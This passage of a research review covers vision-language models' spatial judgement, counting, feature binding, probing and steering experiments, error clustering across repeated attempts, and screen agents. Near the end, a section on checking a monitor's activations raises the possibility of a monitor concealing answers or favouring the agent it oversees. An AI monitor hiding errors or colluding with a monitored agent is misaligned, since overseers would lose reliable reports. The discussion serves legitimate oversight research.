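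Dan then gave the models the same scenes in other forms to find out which step fails. Given floor coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, all three models got 99% to 100% of the items right, so they can apply the relations. Given exact pixel measurements and each object's distance from the camera, the gap on "fits" fell from 32 to 10 points for Opus 5.5, from 65 to 17 for GPT-5.5 and from 45 to 20 for Gemini. Most of the failure on "fits" therefore comes from getting measurements and depths from the picture.

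Dan also asked the models to draw each scene as a map from above. They put most objects in the right order of depth but placed them too close together in that direction. A standard index, which the psychologist Robert Thouless introduced in 1931, measures how much of this flattening a map corrects:

$$\frac{\ln(m/c)}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

Here $m$ is the share of the true depth, relative to width, that the map keeps, and $c$ is the share that a direct copy of the picture would keep. The index is 0 for such a copy and 1 for a correct map. In the medium scenes, a copy keeps 61% of the depth and Opus 5.5's maps keep 83%, so their index is about 0.6. GPT-5.5's maps score about 0 and Gemini's score 0.07.

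People flatten depth too. Dan estimates from earlier experiments that they score about 0.5 when they judge shapes on the ground with one eye. Those people looked at real scenes rather than pictures, so the similarity to Opus 5.5 is only suggestive. The maps also don't explain the individual errors, because a model's answer about whether an object would fit often didn't match its map.

The same weakness appears in photographs, though it rarely matters there. In 600 photographs from CV-Bench, an older test, the three models correctly picked the nearer of two objects 95% to 98% of the time. They did 10 to 22 percentage points worse on the 88 photographs where the object lower in the frame was the farther one than on the rest. Another 600 questions were about which of two objects was closer to a third. GPT-5.5 got 90% of them right overall, but only about half of the 119 where the wrong object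 was closer to the third in the flat picture.

Relying on cues in the picture is reasonable in most scenes. When Dan placed objects at random, the cues for four of the relations were right 82% to 99% of the time. Relying on them is still dangerous for a robot that has to drive through a gap, and it explains how a model can score 95% on photographs without working out the scene's layout. Dan didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

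### Distances in metres

In *Ropedia Xperience 2*, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% on relative position but was right only 27.4% of the time on distance. The best of the 12 models on distance, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 28.6%, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, so the ability to judge distance seems to have improved little in more than a year.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. An answer counts as correct only if it is within 10% of the true distance or within 10 centimetres, whichever is larger. If a model's estimates of longer distances followed a bell curve centred on the true value, a score of 27% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 29% of that value. Such a model would typically estimate that a door four metres away was between three and five metres away. That is accurate enough to describe a room but not to check whether a wardrobe will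 fit. The test has no human score, and people judging distances by eye would also often miss the 10% limit.

People find questions that depend on distance hard even when they don't have to give a number. In Liu and colleagues' simulated rooms, people correctly named the three objects closest to a given object only 25% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 23% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on questions about left and right in the same rooms.

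### Another viewpoint

Models have long struggled to judge where things are from another viewpoint. *SPHERE* (2024) found that the models of its time had trouble with this and with judging distance. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) compared 31 systems with people on SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 items from existing tests. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the systems, at 61.0 against 87.8 for people. The gap was largest in taking another perspective, where even the best system scored 51 points below people.

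The next largest gap, 31 points, was in checking whether a stated relation between objects holds. This seems to conflict with the high scores on relative position. The ambiguity that Kamath and colleagues described may be part of the reason, since the left of a car can mean the car's left or the viewer's. Wang and colleagues had only about 35 items for each of these tasks, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

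GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones are better at combining viewpoints. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs taken inside it. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5.4 scores 0.271, GPT-6 Astra 0.497 and Gemini 4 Carbon 0.586, the same as people.

This is a narrower achievement than drawing an accurate plan. Half the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and most of the rest on the numbers of rooms and doors. Distances don't count, and a mirror image of the apartment can still get full marks, so a model could confuse left with right throughout without losing points. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. Even so, the jump from 0.271 to 0.586 suggests that SpatialGen-Bench understates what the best models of late 2026 could do.

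Models also still had difficulty manipulating imagined shapes early in 2026. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 50% of problems in one such task, while people in an earlier study solved about 79%.

### What a flat screen requires

A screen is flat, so a screenshot shows the relative sizes and positions of things as they are. A button that looks wider than a gap between two others is wider, so judging by appearance, which misled models in CueClash, gives the right answer. A screen agent or monitor rarely needs to estimate distances in metres or work out how things look from another viewpoint, except in programs that show maps, photographs or three-dimensional designs. The main exception in ordinary software is a window or dialog box that covers part of another window.

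The remaining judgments are about coarse relations, such as which of two lists contains a file, and positions in pixels. Leading models are mostly reliable on coarse relations in photographs, and there is some evidence that they can also measure pixels. When Dan asked Opus 5.5 only to mark the boxes around visible objects, its boxes typically overlapped the correct ones by 97.7% of their combined area. For a square 100 pixels wide, that is a sideways error of about one pixel. But Dan's objects were plain coloured solids, which are easier to outline than a small grey icon in a crowded toolbar.

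Across a broad range of models, results on actual screens are weaker. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested 19 models, some of them small, by asking for the element to the left or right of another. Fifteen did better with "left of", and the average difference was 17 points. One likely reason is that Western software puts many of its most-used controls on the left, so a model can succeed by defaulting to those controls. When a model's answer landed on one of the candidate elements, it was the correct one 97% of the time for "left of" and 72% for "right of". On the smallest targets, the models were right only 9% of the time. The delete icons in the nine-file example are small and to the right of the file names.

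## Where inside the model is the right answer lost?

When a model miscounts a few shapes in a tidy drawing, its encoder has usually represented all of them, and the error arises later, in the language model. Some of these errors occur in the last step, where the model turns its final activations into a word. Retraining that step helps much less with photographs than with drawings, and models often miscount objects in realistic scenes for other reasons too. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because collecting it requires access to a model's activations.

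### Probes, masking and steering

A linear probe takes a vector $x$ of activations from some layer of the model, computes $w \cdot x + b$ and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. Researchers run the model on pictures with known answers, record the activations and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs fit those answers, without changing the model. They then test the probe on new pictures. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the answer, as the NumerosityVLM probes may have learned the total area of the dots.

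Masking removes information by stopping the model from attending to certain image patches. If the answer changes as researchers predicted, it depends on those patches.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. If the model then answers more questions correctly, the activations where the vector was added influence its answers, but the improvement might not come from anything in the picture.

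*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes and steering can together misleadingly suggest that a model has the right answer but fails to use it. When asked whether one object was above or below another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. A linear probe recovered the right answer 94% of the time, and steering raised the model's accuracy to 79%. But when Liao and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank grey rectangle, the model still scored 60%, and steering still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the original pictures.

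The model answered "above" far too often, and Liao and colleagues conclude that steering had acted on this bias. The bias alone can't explain the probe's 94% score, because a fixed preference doesn't indicate which objects are below others. The probe may have relied on the names in the question, since lamps are usually above tables, or on visual information that the model didn't use. Running the probe on the blank pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

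In the same control, removing the picture lowered the model's accuracy on left-right questions from 82% to 49%, so the model did use the picture to answer them. On front-back questions, removing the picture raised accuracy from 31% to 45%, so the picture had made the model's answers worse. Liao and colleagues report the same three patterns across 14 models.

### A small model that counts stones

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* tests whether a model that can count to 99 in text, but has trained only on pictures with at most 49 objects, can count 75 objects in a picture. To control the training data, the researchers at ETH Zurich trained a very small model from scratch, with two layers each in its encoder and language model.

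The model first learned to count up to 99 occurrences of a given character in strings of text. It then learned to count up to 49 black stones in pictures of 19-by-19 Go boards, while training on text continued so that it wouldn't forget the larger numbers. The boards also contained varying numbers of white stones, which kept the model from relying on the total area covered. Each stone was exactly the size of one image patch.

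The model was always right within the range it had trained on. Its accuracy on pictures of 50 or more stones was 0%, but its accuracy on text stayed at 100% up to 99 characters. For example, it could count 75 characters and write "75", but it never gave that answer for a picture of 75 stones.

To find out whether the encoder had missed the extra stones, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell whether a patch contained a black stone, using only boards with up to 49 of them. They then added up its answers over the whole board:

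$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for patch $i$ and $f(z_i)$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. The total matched the true number on boards with up to 120 stones, so the encoder registers the stones. But it was the researchers who did the adding. The probe shows that the model has what it needs to count, and leaves open whether the model ever forms a total. It was also an easy test, since each patch holds one black stone, one white stone or none.

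Next, the researchers masked the patches of $k$ black stones on boards where the model normally counted correctly. If the model counts those stones, its answer should fall by exactly $k$. The answer fell by that amount nearly every time for one to three stones, slightly less often for four, and about three-quarters of the time for five. The model's answers therefore depend on the stones that the probe detects, at least on boards with up to 49 of them.

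Another task tested whether the model can represent larger numbers. The model, again trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, was given a board and a string of text and had to say whether the number of stones equalled the number of characters. With 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although it couldn't name any of these numbers. Its accuracy declined within that range and fell to the level of guessing from 100 upwards. This is the best evidence that the model forms some kind of total beyond 49, though it could be rough if the unequal pairs differed by a lot.

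When the model was wrong, it often answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer. The researchers interpret this as the model falling back on familiar answers. But it writes numbers one digit at a time, so some of the 5s and 6s could be unfinished numbers in the fifties or sixties.

The researchers propose that the model represents numbers separately for pictures and for text, and that the two representations aren't linked for numbers it has seen only in text. As evidence, they identified the attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention within a layer) that the model needs for each task. In 73.58% of cases, no head was needed for both counting stones and counting characters. But the model's language part has only four heads, so if each task needed a single head, chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time anyway.

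### The same test on Qwen3-VL-32B

A full-size model might fail for other reasons, so *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* repeats part of the experiment on Qwen3-VL-32B. The boards had 6 by 6 positions and up to 20 black stones, and the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The model's accuracy on pictures fell sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy on text stayed above 50%. Its answers for pictures were widely scattered, but its wrong answers on text were often off by one.

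The sum of the probe's answers across all patches was again off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The probes were still more than 99% accurate in the first 40 layers of the language model, and slightly less accurate in the last 20 or so.

The two models resemble each other less than these results suggest. The small model failed exactly when the number of objects went beyond the range in its training pictures. Qwen3-VL has almost certainly trained on many pictures of six or eight objects, so unfamiliar numbers can't explain its errors there. The researchers ran the masking and comparison tests only on the small model. For Qwen3-VL, they show that the individual stones remain visible in the activations, but not that the model has added them up.

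Go boards also seem to be unusually hard for these models. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller member of the same family, correctly counted one to nine objects of the same shape and colour on a white background 91% of the time in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026). The grid or the white stones may therefore account for much of the collapse.

### From the final activations to a word

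If a model forms a total, the total should be present in the last vector before the answer. The output layer multiplies this vector by a large matrix to give every possible token a score. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, looked for the count just before this step. They asked models to count one to nine coloured shapes on a black background and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer.

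In LLaVA-OneVision, the classifier at the last layer was almost always right, while the model itself scored 67%. Alghisi and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models of this type and concluded that the output layer was the main source of errors. They then retrained only that layer in five models. On the drawings, average accuracy rose from 61% to 78%, which removed about 44% of the errors. InternVL3 gained the most, at 21 points. When they did the same with photographs, accuracy rose from 58% to 62%, which removed only about 11% of the errors.

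On the drawings, linear classifiers could read the count almost perfectly, but the retrained output layers reached only 78%. The output layer is also linear, so it should be able to do as well. The retrained layers probably did worse because their test was harder, with new arrangements and new kinds of object. The classifiers were trained and tested on parts of a collection that repeats each arrangement of shapes 24 times, in different shapes and colours. Unless the split kept all 24 versions together, a classifier could recognise arrangements from its training. The 78% is therefore probably a better guide to how well the final activations represent the count.

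In *RepProbe*, a video study that avoids this problem, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models how many times an action was repeated, from 1 to 20. They never used clips from the same source video for both training and testing. In the strongest general models, a linear probe on the vector passed to the output layer was substantially more accurate than the model's answer. The probe was also substantially more accurate on artificial clips that all lasted four seconds, so it wasn't simply measuring length. The models' answers clustered on a few numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal stress that a model doesn't necessarily use a count that a probe can read.

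El-Shangiti and colleagues trained probes on four models to predict either the true number of objects or the model's answer. The probes for the true number reached their best accuracy in earlier layers, which suggests that the models represent the right number before they compute an answer. But all the objects were the same size, so these probes, too, may have relied partly on the area the objects covered. The two sets of probes also used different directions in the activations, especially when the probes were nonlinear. This is weak evidence of a mismatch inside the model, because nonlinear probes can perform the same task with very different weights.

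To test whether the count affects the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. They changed its activations $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert},$$

where $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$ are a probe's weights for the true number and for the model's wrong answer. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, the root mean square of the elements of $x$, scales it to the size of the activations. On one of four sets of drawings, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two others it rose by 6 to 8 points. Pushing in random directions didn't help, and pushing too hard in the right direction did harm.

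The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the steering direction. Pushing a model towards the right number can raise its accuracy even if its activations don't encode how many objects there are. Even with this help, steering corrected only about a quarter of the wrong answers on the set where it worked best. A stricter test would steer the model towards whatever number the probe reads from its activations.

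### How a model finds the right object

Feature binding poses a similar puzzle, because an encoder's patch vectors can record almost perfectly which colour goes with which shape in an uncluttered picture. Assouel and colleagues worked out how one language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, retrieves this information. The model had to complete captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a", where the picture also contained another object. It does this in three steps:

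1. In about layers 5 to 15, it matches the objects already in the caption to their positions in the picture.
2. In layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads work out the position of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads attend to the patches at that position and fetch the object's colour and shape.

The position identifies an object without describing it, like a row number in a table. Psychologists have proposed that people have similar mental pointers, which Trick and Pylyshyn used to explain subitizing.

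Assouel and colleagues tested this account by trying to produce a particular mistake. They showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one. An attention head finds an image patch by comparing a query vector with each patch's key vector. The researchers calculated the average difference between keys at two positions and used it to swap the positions recorded in two objects' keys. If the model looks objects up by position, it should then report the other object's colour. It did so 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions, when they made the change in layers 21 to 28. Changing earlier layers alone had much less effect. This is stronger evidence than a general change in accuracy, because the researchers predicted which wrong colour the model would name.

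The position signal is weaker when objects share features, which is also when binding errors are most common. With nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time if each had its own colour and shape, but 89% of the time if the nine objects combined three colours with three shapes. With 16 objects, sharing features lowered accuracy from 79% to 59%. Assouel and colleagues then took the pictures with shared features and replaced the activations at layer 18 with average activations from pictures without shared features in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to shared features.

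The replacement gave the model a location but not what was there, so the model still had to get the colour and shape from the picture. That makes the result more convincing than one obtained by steering a model towards a known answer. The cause of the other half of the loss is unclear, as is why shared features weaken the position signal.

In the list of nine files, a model that works this way would find the flag for Contract by locating row 3 and reading the colour there. If its signal for the position were too imprecise, it could read the blue flag in row 2 instead. This error seems plausible on screens because rows in a list look much alike. However, the experiments covered only one model and simple shapes.

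### Facts that a model can report but doesn't use

A model can also state a fact correctly when asked and then fail to use it. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) gave three Qwen3.5 models 160 problems based on 80 scenes. In one request, they asked how many of certain objects the scene contained. In another, they described two changes in words and asked how many there would be afterwards. In a third, they repeated the problem but supplied the correct starting number.

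The 9-billion-parameter model gave the right starting number for 100 problems but solved only 50 of them. It solved the other 50 when it was given the number. The table divides each model's failures by whether the model could report the starting number. The column for wrong starting numbers is calculated from Zhang and Lu's other figures.

| Model | Problems failed | Failed despite reporting the starting number correctly | Of these, solved once given the number | Failed after reporting a wrong starting number |
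|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 116 | 64 | 35 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 104 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 11 | 11 | 55 |

The largest model rarely failed to use a number it could report, but it was no better than the smaller ones at getting the number from the picture. In five-sixths of its failures, the starting number was also wrong. These results can't show whether its encoder missed some objects or its language model miscounted them.

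In problems about relations such as "behind", giving the two larger models the correct relation helped far more when the prompt presented it as the starting point than when the prompt marked it as irrelevant. The 27-billion-parameter model solved all 47 problems in the first case, 14 in the second, and four with no help. Zhang and Lu also tried inserting the information directly into the 9-billion-parameter model's activations, but this didn't have the same effect as stating it in words.

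Experiments with three-dimensional objects show even more clearly that a model can receive the information it needs to count correctly and still give the wrong answer. Researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B two views of each object, which was made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, and asked how many blocks of each colour it contained. The model got every colour right for only 3.0% of the objects, while people did so for 93.3%. A probe that learns which image patches to attend to recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects from the vectors that enter the language model.

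The comparison exaggerates how much the model loses, because the probe had trained on 800 labelled objects. After the language model trained on 800 such objects, with the encoder unchanged, it reached 68.6%. The information was available, but the model hadn't learned to extract it for this task. Other comparisons between probes and models have the same weakness, since a probe always trains on the exact question it has to answer.

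The researchers then asked the trained model which colours were most common. On the objects for which it had counted every colour correctly, it was right 99.4% of the time when it received its own counts as text, but only 40.8% of the time when it had to answer from the pictures. It could perceive the blocks well enough to count them, and it could compare the counts in text, but it apparently didn't count the blocks internally when asked something else about them.

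The small Go-board model had the opposite problem and could compare numbers that it couldn't name. Models may therefore learn a separate route from picture to answer for each kind of question, instead of forming one count that they use for every answer. If so, the right answer isn't always lost at the same point. In tidy pictures, most of the loss occurs after the encoder, partly in naming and partly in collecting and using the encoder's information. Failures in the encoder itself probably matter more in cluttered scenes, because encoders hold less information about which features go together when objects hide one another.

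### Reading a monitor's internal state

These findings suggest checking a monitor's activations as well as its answer. Suppose a screen agent's double click leaves six files in a list but the monitor reports seven. If the encoder represented six rows, a probe that detects rows could still find six. This requires access to the activations, which most customers of Anthropic or OpenAI don't have. Checking them also wouldn't help if the encoder had missed something.

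A probe can also make the same mistakes as the monitor. In the task description, the user wants two of nine files deleted, and in most runs seven remain. A probe trained mainly on successful runs could learn to derive "seven" from the description and approve failed runs as well. The blank-picture test that Liao and colleagues used would help detect this. If the probe still outputs "seven" when the screenshot is a grey rectangle, it isn't using the screenshot. Developers should also test the probe on failed runs that have the same task description as successful ones.

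Another approach is to train a detector to predict from the activations whether the monitor's answer is wrong. El-Shangiti and colleagues built such detectors for counting. For InternVL2-1B, the detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, was above 90%. But the model was wrong about three-quarters of the time, so a detector that flagged every answer would score about 85%, if F1 was calculated for detecting errors. The detectors did less well on the Qwen3-VL models, which make fewer mistakes and so provide fewer examples to learn from. A monitor accurate enough to be useful should also make few mistakes, so its errors would be harder to learn to detect.

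El-Shangiti and colleagues also used the detectors to decide when to tell a model that its answer was wrong and ask again. In the best case, this raised accuracy from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again every time raised it to 50.9%, so in that case the detector saved computing time but didn't improve accuracy over always asking again.

When a monitor reports the wrong count but a probe recovers the right one, that doesn't show the monitor was hiding the answer. In these experiments, models often gave wrong answers to harmless questions about stones and blocks even though a probe could recover the right ones. A developer would need other evidence to suspect concealment, such as errors that consistently favour the agent being monitored.

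## How often does a model fail a question it can answer?

The best models of late 2026 answer about 97% of easy questions correctly on a single attempt. Their errors tend to recur on the same questions, so asking again or taking a vote among several answers corrects fewer of them than it would if the errors were independent. Long runs without any error are also more common than they would be with independent errors, but the runs with errors contain more of them.

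### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of how reliably models answer questions that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 prompts, which are grouped into 136 families of one seed question and three close variants. In one public question, the model is given a picture of a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Both require feature binding, and the first also requires counting.

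A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call this score family pass^4. It is stricter than repeating one prompt because small changes to a question can change a model's answer, as Khemlani and colleagues found when they reworded questions in TableTest.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but passed only 85.8% of families on average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives some individual scores. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2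 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third, and notes that the ranking could change with the models' reasoning settings.

Kelly and colleagues compare these scores with a more lenient one, family pass@4, on which the top five models all score 100%. Even the model that passed 18.6% of families on the strict score got at least 98.5% on the lenient one, so the lenient score presumably requires only one right answer somewhere in a family. The difference between the two scores ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points and combines two kinds of failure. A model may answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, or it may always get one variant right and another wrong. Only the first kind is a failure on a question the model has shown it can answer.

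### Errors of sight

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the exam's prompts include images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images and 228 with text only. If visual errors occur only on prompts with images, the average prompt with an image produces about twice as many wrong answers as the average text-only prompt, or slightly more.

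Rojas also reports a finer breakdown of the wrong answers, citing DeepMind's technical report. Errors about position, direction or the course of a path make up 31%, miscounts 23%, and other visual errors, such as naming the wrong colour, 19%.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because writing more gives a model no new information about the picture. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) argues that reasoning can even weaken a model's use of the image. Part of its evidence is that most errors made by Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about images, were errors of perception. That alone doesn't show that reasoning caused them, since the model might have misread the same images without it.

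### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues wrote the seed questions in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This leaves out the many easy questions that models never miss, so the exam's scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions.

The exam could include many questions that models nearly always answer correctly, despite the filter. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in their 20 combined attempts is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the filter gives OpenAI's models a small advantage.

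The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% is higher, but it also covers the variants, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, sixteen answers would all be right only 21% of the time, but people's errors probably cluster too, for example on which mugs count as being in front.

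### Errors that come back

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every answer, it would pass $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%. The table compares this rate with the pass rates that other patterns of error would produce at the same single-attempt accuracy.

| Pattern of errors | Families passed |
|---|---|
| Every answer is independent | 70.1% |
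| Each prompt is always right or always wrong, regardless of the others in its family | 91.5% |
| Each family is always right or always wrong | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's actual result | 92.4% |

The actual result is slightly above the second row, so some failures must affect several versions of the same question. The error count also shows this. Faisal reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, which makes 3,264 answers, and about 72 of Astra's were wrong. Astra failed 7.6% of families, or about ten, so each failed family had about seven wrong answers on average, more than the six that a single prompt can produce.

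The other leading models show a similar but weaker pattern. A model with 97% accuracy on single attempts would pass 61% of families if its errors were independent, and 89% if it got each prompt either always right or always wrong. The top five models averaged 85.8%, much closer to the second figure. A few of the recurring errors may come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which would count against a model on every attempt.

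*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow a winding path through a picture and list the colours along it, and ran the test three times. Each model tended to fail on the same pictures each time. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0.64 for Kimi K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. Independent slips seem unlikely to match this often, even though some wrong sequences, such as one with two neighbouring colours swapped, are more likely than others.

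*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) repeatedly asked vision-language models to list the objects in an image. On object-detection datasets, 76% to 99% of the objects that a model missed were missing from all of its lists. On screenshots, the range was 73% to 94%. A statistical model in which every object has the same chance of being reported didn't fit the data for any of the 12 combinations of vision-language model and detection dataset. A beta-binomial model, in which that chance varies from object to object, did fit.

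The strength of such clustering can be expressed as an intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if each question is always right or always wrong. If a model's average error rate is $\mu$, the chance that it repeats an error on a second attempt is

$$P(\text{wrong again} \mid \text{wrong once}) = \mu + \rho(1-\mu).$$

*From Seeing to Reporting* found error correlations of 0.60 to 0.98 for objects that were really there. At an error rate of 1%, even the lowest correlation gives a missed object a 60% chance of being missed again, compared with 1% if errors were independent.

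### Asking again and taking a vote

Suppose a developer asks a model the same question three times and accepts the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, two or more will be wrong only 0.14% of the time, so the vote removes about 94% of the errors. But voting doesn't help if the errors all fall on questions the model always gets wrong.

Voting can even raise the error rate. If all the errors come from the 3.3% of questions that the model gets wrong two times in three, its error rate on a single attempt is still 2.2%. But on those questions, two or more of the three answers are wrong 74% of the time. If the wrong answers agree with each other, voting raises the overall error rate to 2.4%.

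When a model's wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can still get the most votes across several samples, even if most of the samples are wrong, so it matters how often models repeat the same wrong answer. *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) tested models on pictures related to radio signals and took four samples per question. Open models gave the same wrong answer all four times on 25.2% of questions, and proprietary models did so on 8.1%. Part of that difference reflects how often each group was wrong. The five proprietary models got about 21% of the questions wrong at first, so roughly two-fifths of those errors were repeated in all four samples.

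About a third of the open models' errors came from a preference for a particular answer letter. Voting can't correct this preference, because it affects every sample. Telling the models that they were wrong didn't reliably help either. The proprietary models corrected only 75.5% of their errors on questions with two possible answers, even though this feedback reveals the right one.

Asking twice can instead be used to flag possible errors, with a person checking any question on which the two answers differ. But this misses errors where the model gives the same wrong answer both times. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors in choosing where to click, while a different model shared fewer of them.

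### Consistency on scientific images

Harder questions make it easier to tell inconsistency from inability. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks that require reading laboratory images, such as gels, microscope pictures and DNA maps. Scientists in the relevant field find them straightforward. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models tools for running code and enlarging images, ran every task three times, and counted a task as solved only if all three answers were right. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101.

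Two of the models solved about the same number of tasks at least once but differed greatly in consistency. The last two columns are approximate because Artificial Analysis says only that each model solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 30% | 25% |

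GPT-6 Astra failed at least one attempt on about one in six of the tasks that it solved at least once, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on about two in five. Each model had only three attempts at each task, so it might occasionally be able to solve some of the tasks in the last column too.

Here too, GPT-6 Astra's errors cluster on certain tasks. Its accuracy on single attempts must be between about 67% and 71%. If its errors were independent, it would get all three attempts right on 30% to 36% of tasks and all three wrong on 2% to 4%. Kimi's errors vary more between attempts, so voting across attempts could help it more. GPT-6 Astra's larger problem is the quarter of tasks it never solved.

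These tasks also require scientific knowledge, and the models choose how to inspect each image, so not all the variation comes from perception. But one example shows how a model can repeat a misreading within a single attempt. The task was to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, labeled 22, from its height in a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 looked at images 20 times and drew reference lines, but answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the height of the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot, so repeating the measurement could make its answer look better supported but could not correct it.

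### Two hundred screenshots

A screen agent or a monitor may have to read hundreds of screenshots in one run. If it reads each one correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads 200 without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an accuracy of 99.95% per screenshot. Fewer runs would fail than contain an error, because some misreadings are harmless and an agent may notice others and recover.

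Clustering changes the 13% only if some of the screenshots resemble each other, as they do when an agent works through a list of files and sees almost the same window each time. The next table assumes that a run consists of groups of similar screenshots and that the model reads either all or none of the screenshots in a group correctly. Accuracy is 99% throughout, so the average is always two misreadings per run.

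| Different screens in a run of 200 | Runs without a misreading | Average misreadings in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 2.3 |
| 50, each seen 4 times | 61% | 5 |
| 20, each seen 10 times | 82% | 11 |
| 1, seen 200 times | 99% | 200 |

Clustering therefore makes error-free runs more common but makes errors harder to catch within a run. In the nine-file example, an agent that overlooks the red flag on Guidelines in one screenshot will probably overlook it in the next, so checking a second screenshot before deleting anything gives little protection. Real screens probably fall between the extremes in the table, since moving a file up a row or resizing a window may be enough to change the model's answer.

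The errors also fall unevenly on users. If a model with an average accuracy of 99% misreads the status column of one accounting program, the people who use that program may get a wrong result in nearly every run, while other users get none.

For the same reason, repeating a test on a few screens reveals little about how a model will do on others. If a developer collects $n$ answers by showing each screen $m$ times, they are worth only about

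$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers for estimating average accuracy. With ten screens shown 20 times each and a correlation of 0.8, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Testing 200 different screens once each would give a far better estimate.

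## What goes wrong when a model acts on a screen?

The best models of late 2026 seldom miss the spot they mean to click. They more often fail because they misread the screen, choose the wrong action or stop before the task is done. Smaller open models click in the wrong place much more often, and those clicks usually land on another working control rather than on empty background. The software around the model also causes some failures by giving it a false or outdated picture of the screen.

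### From instruction to click

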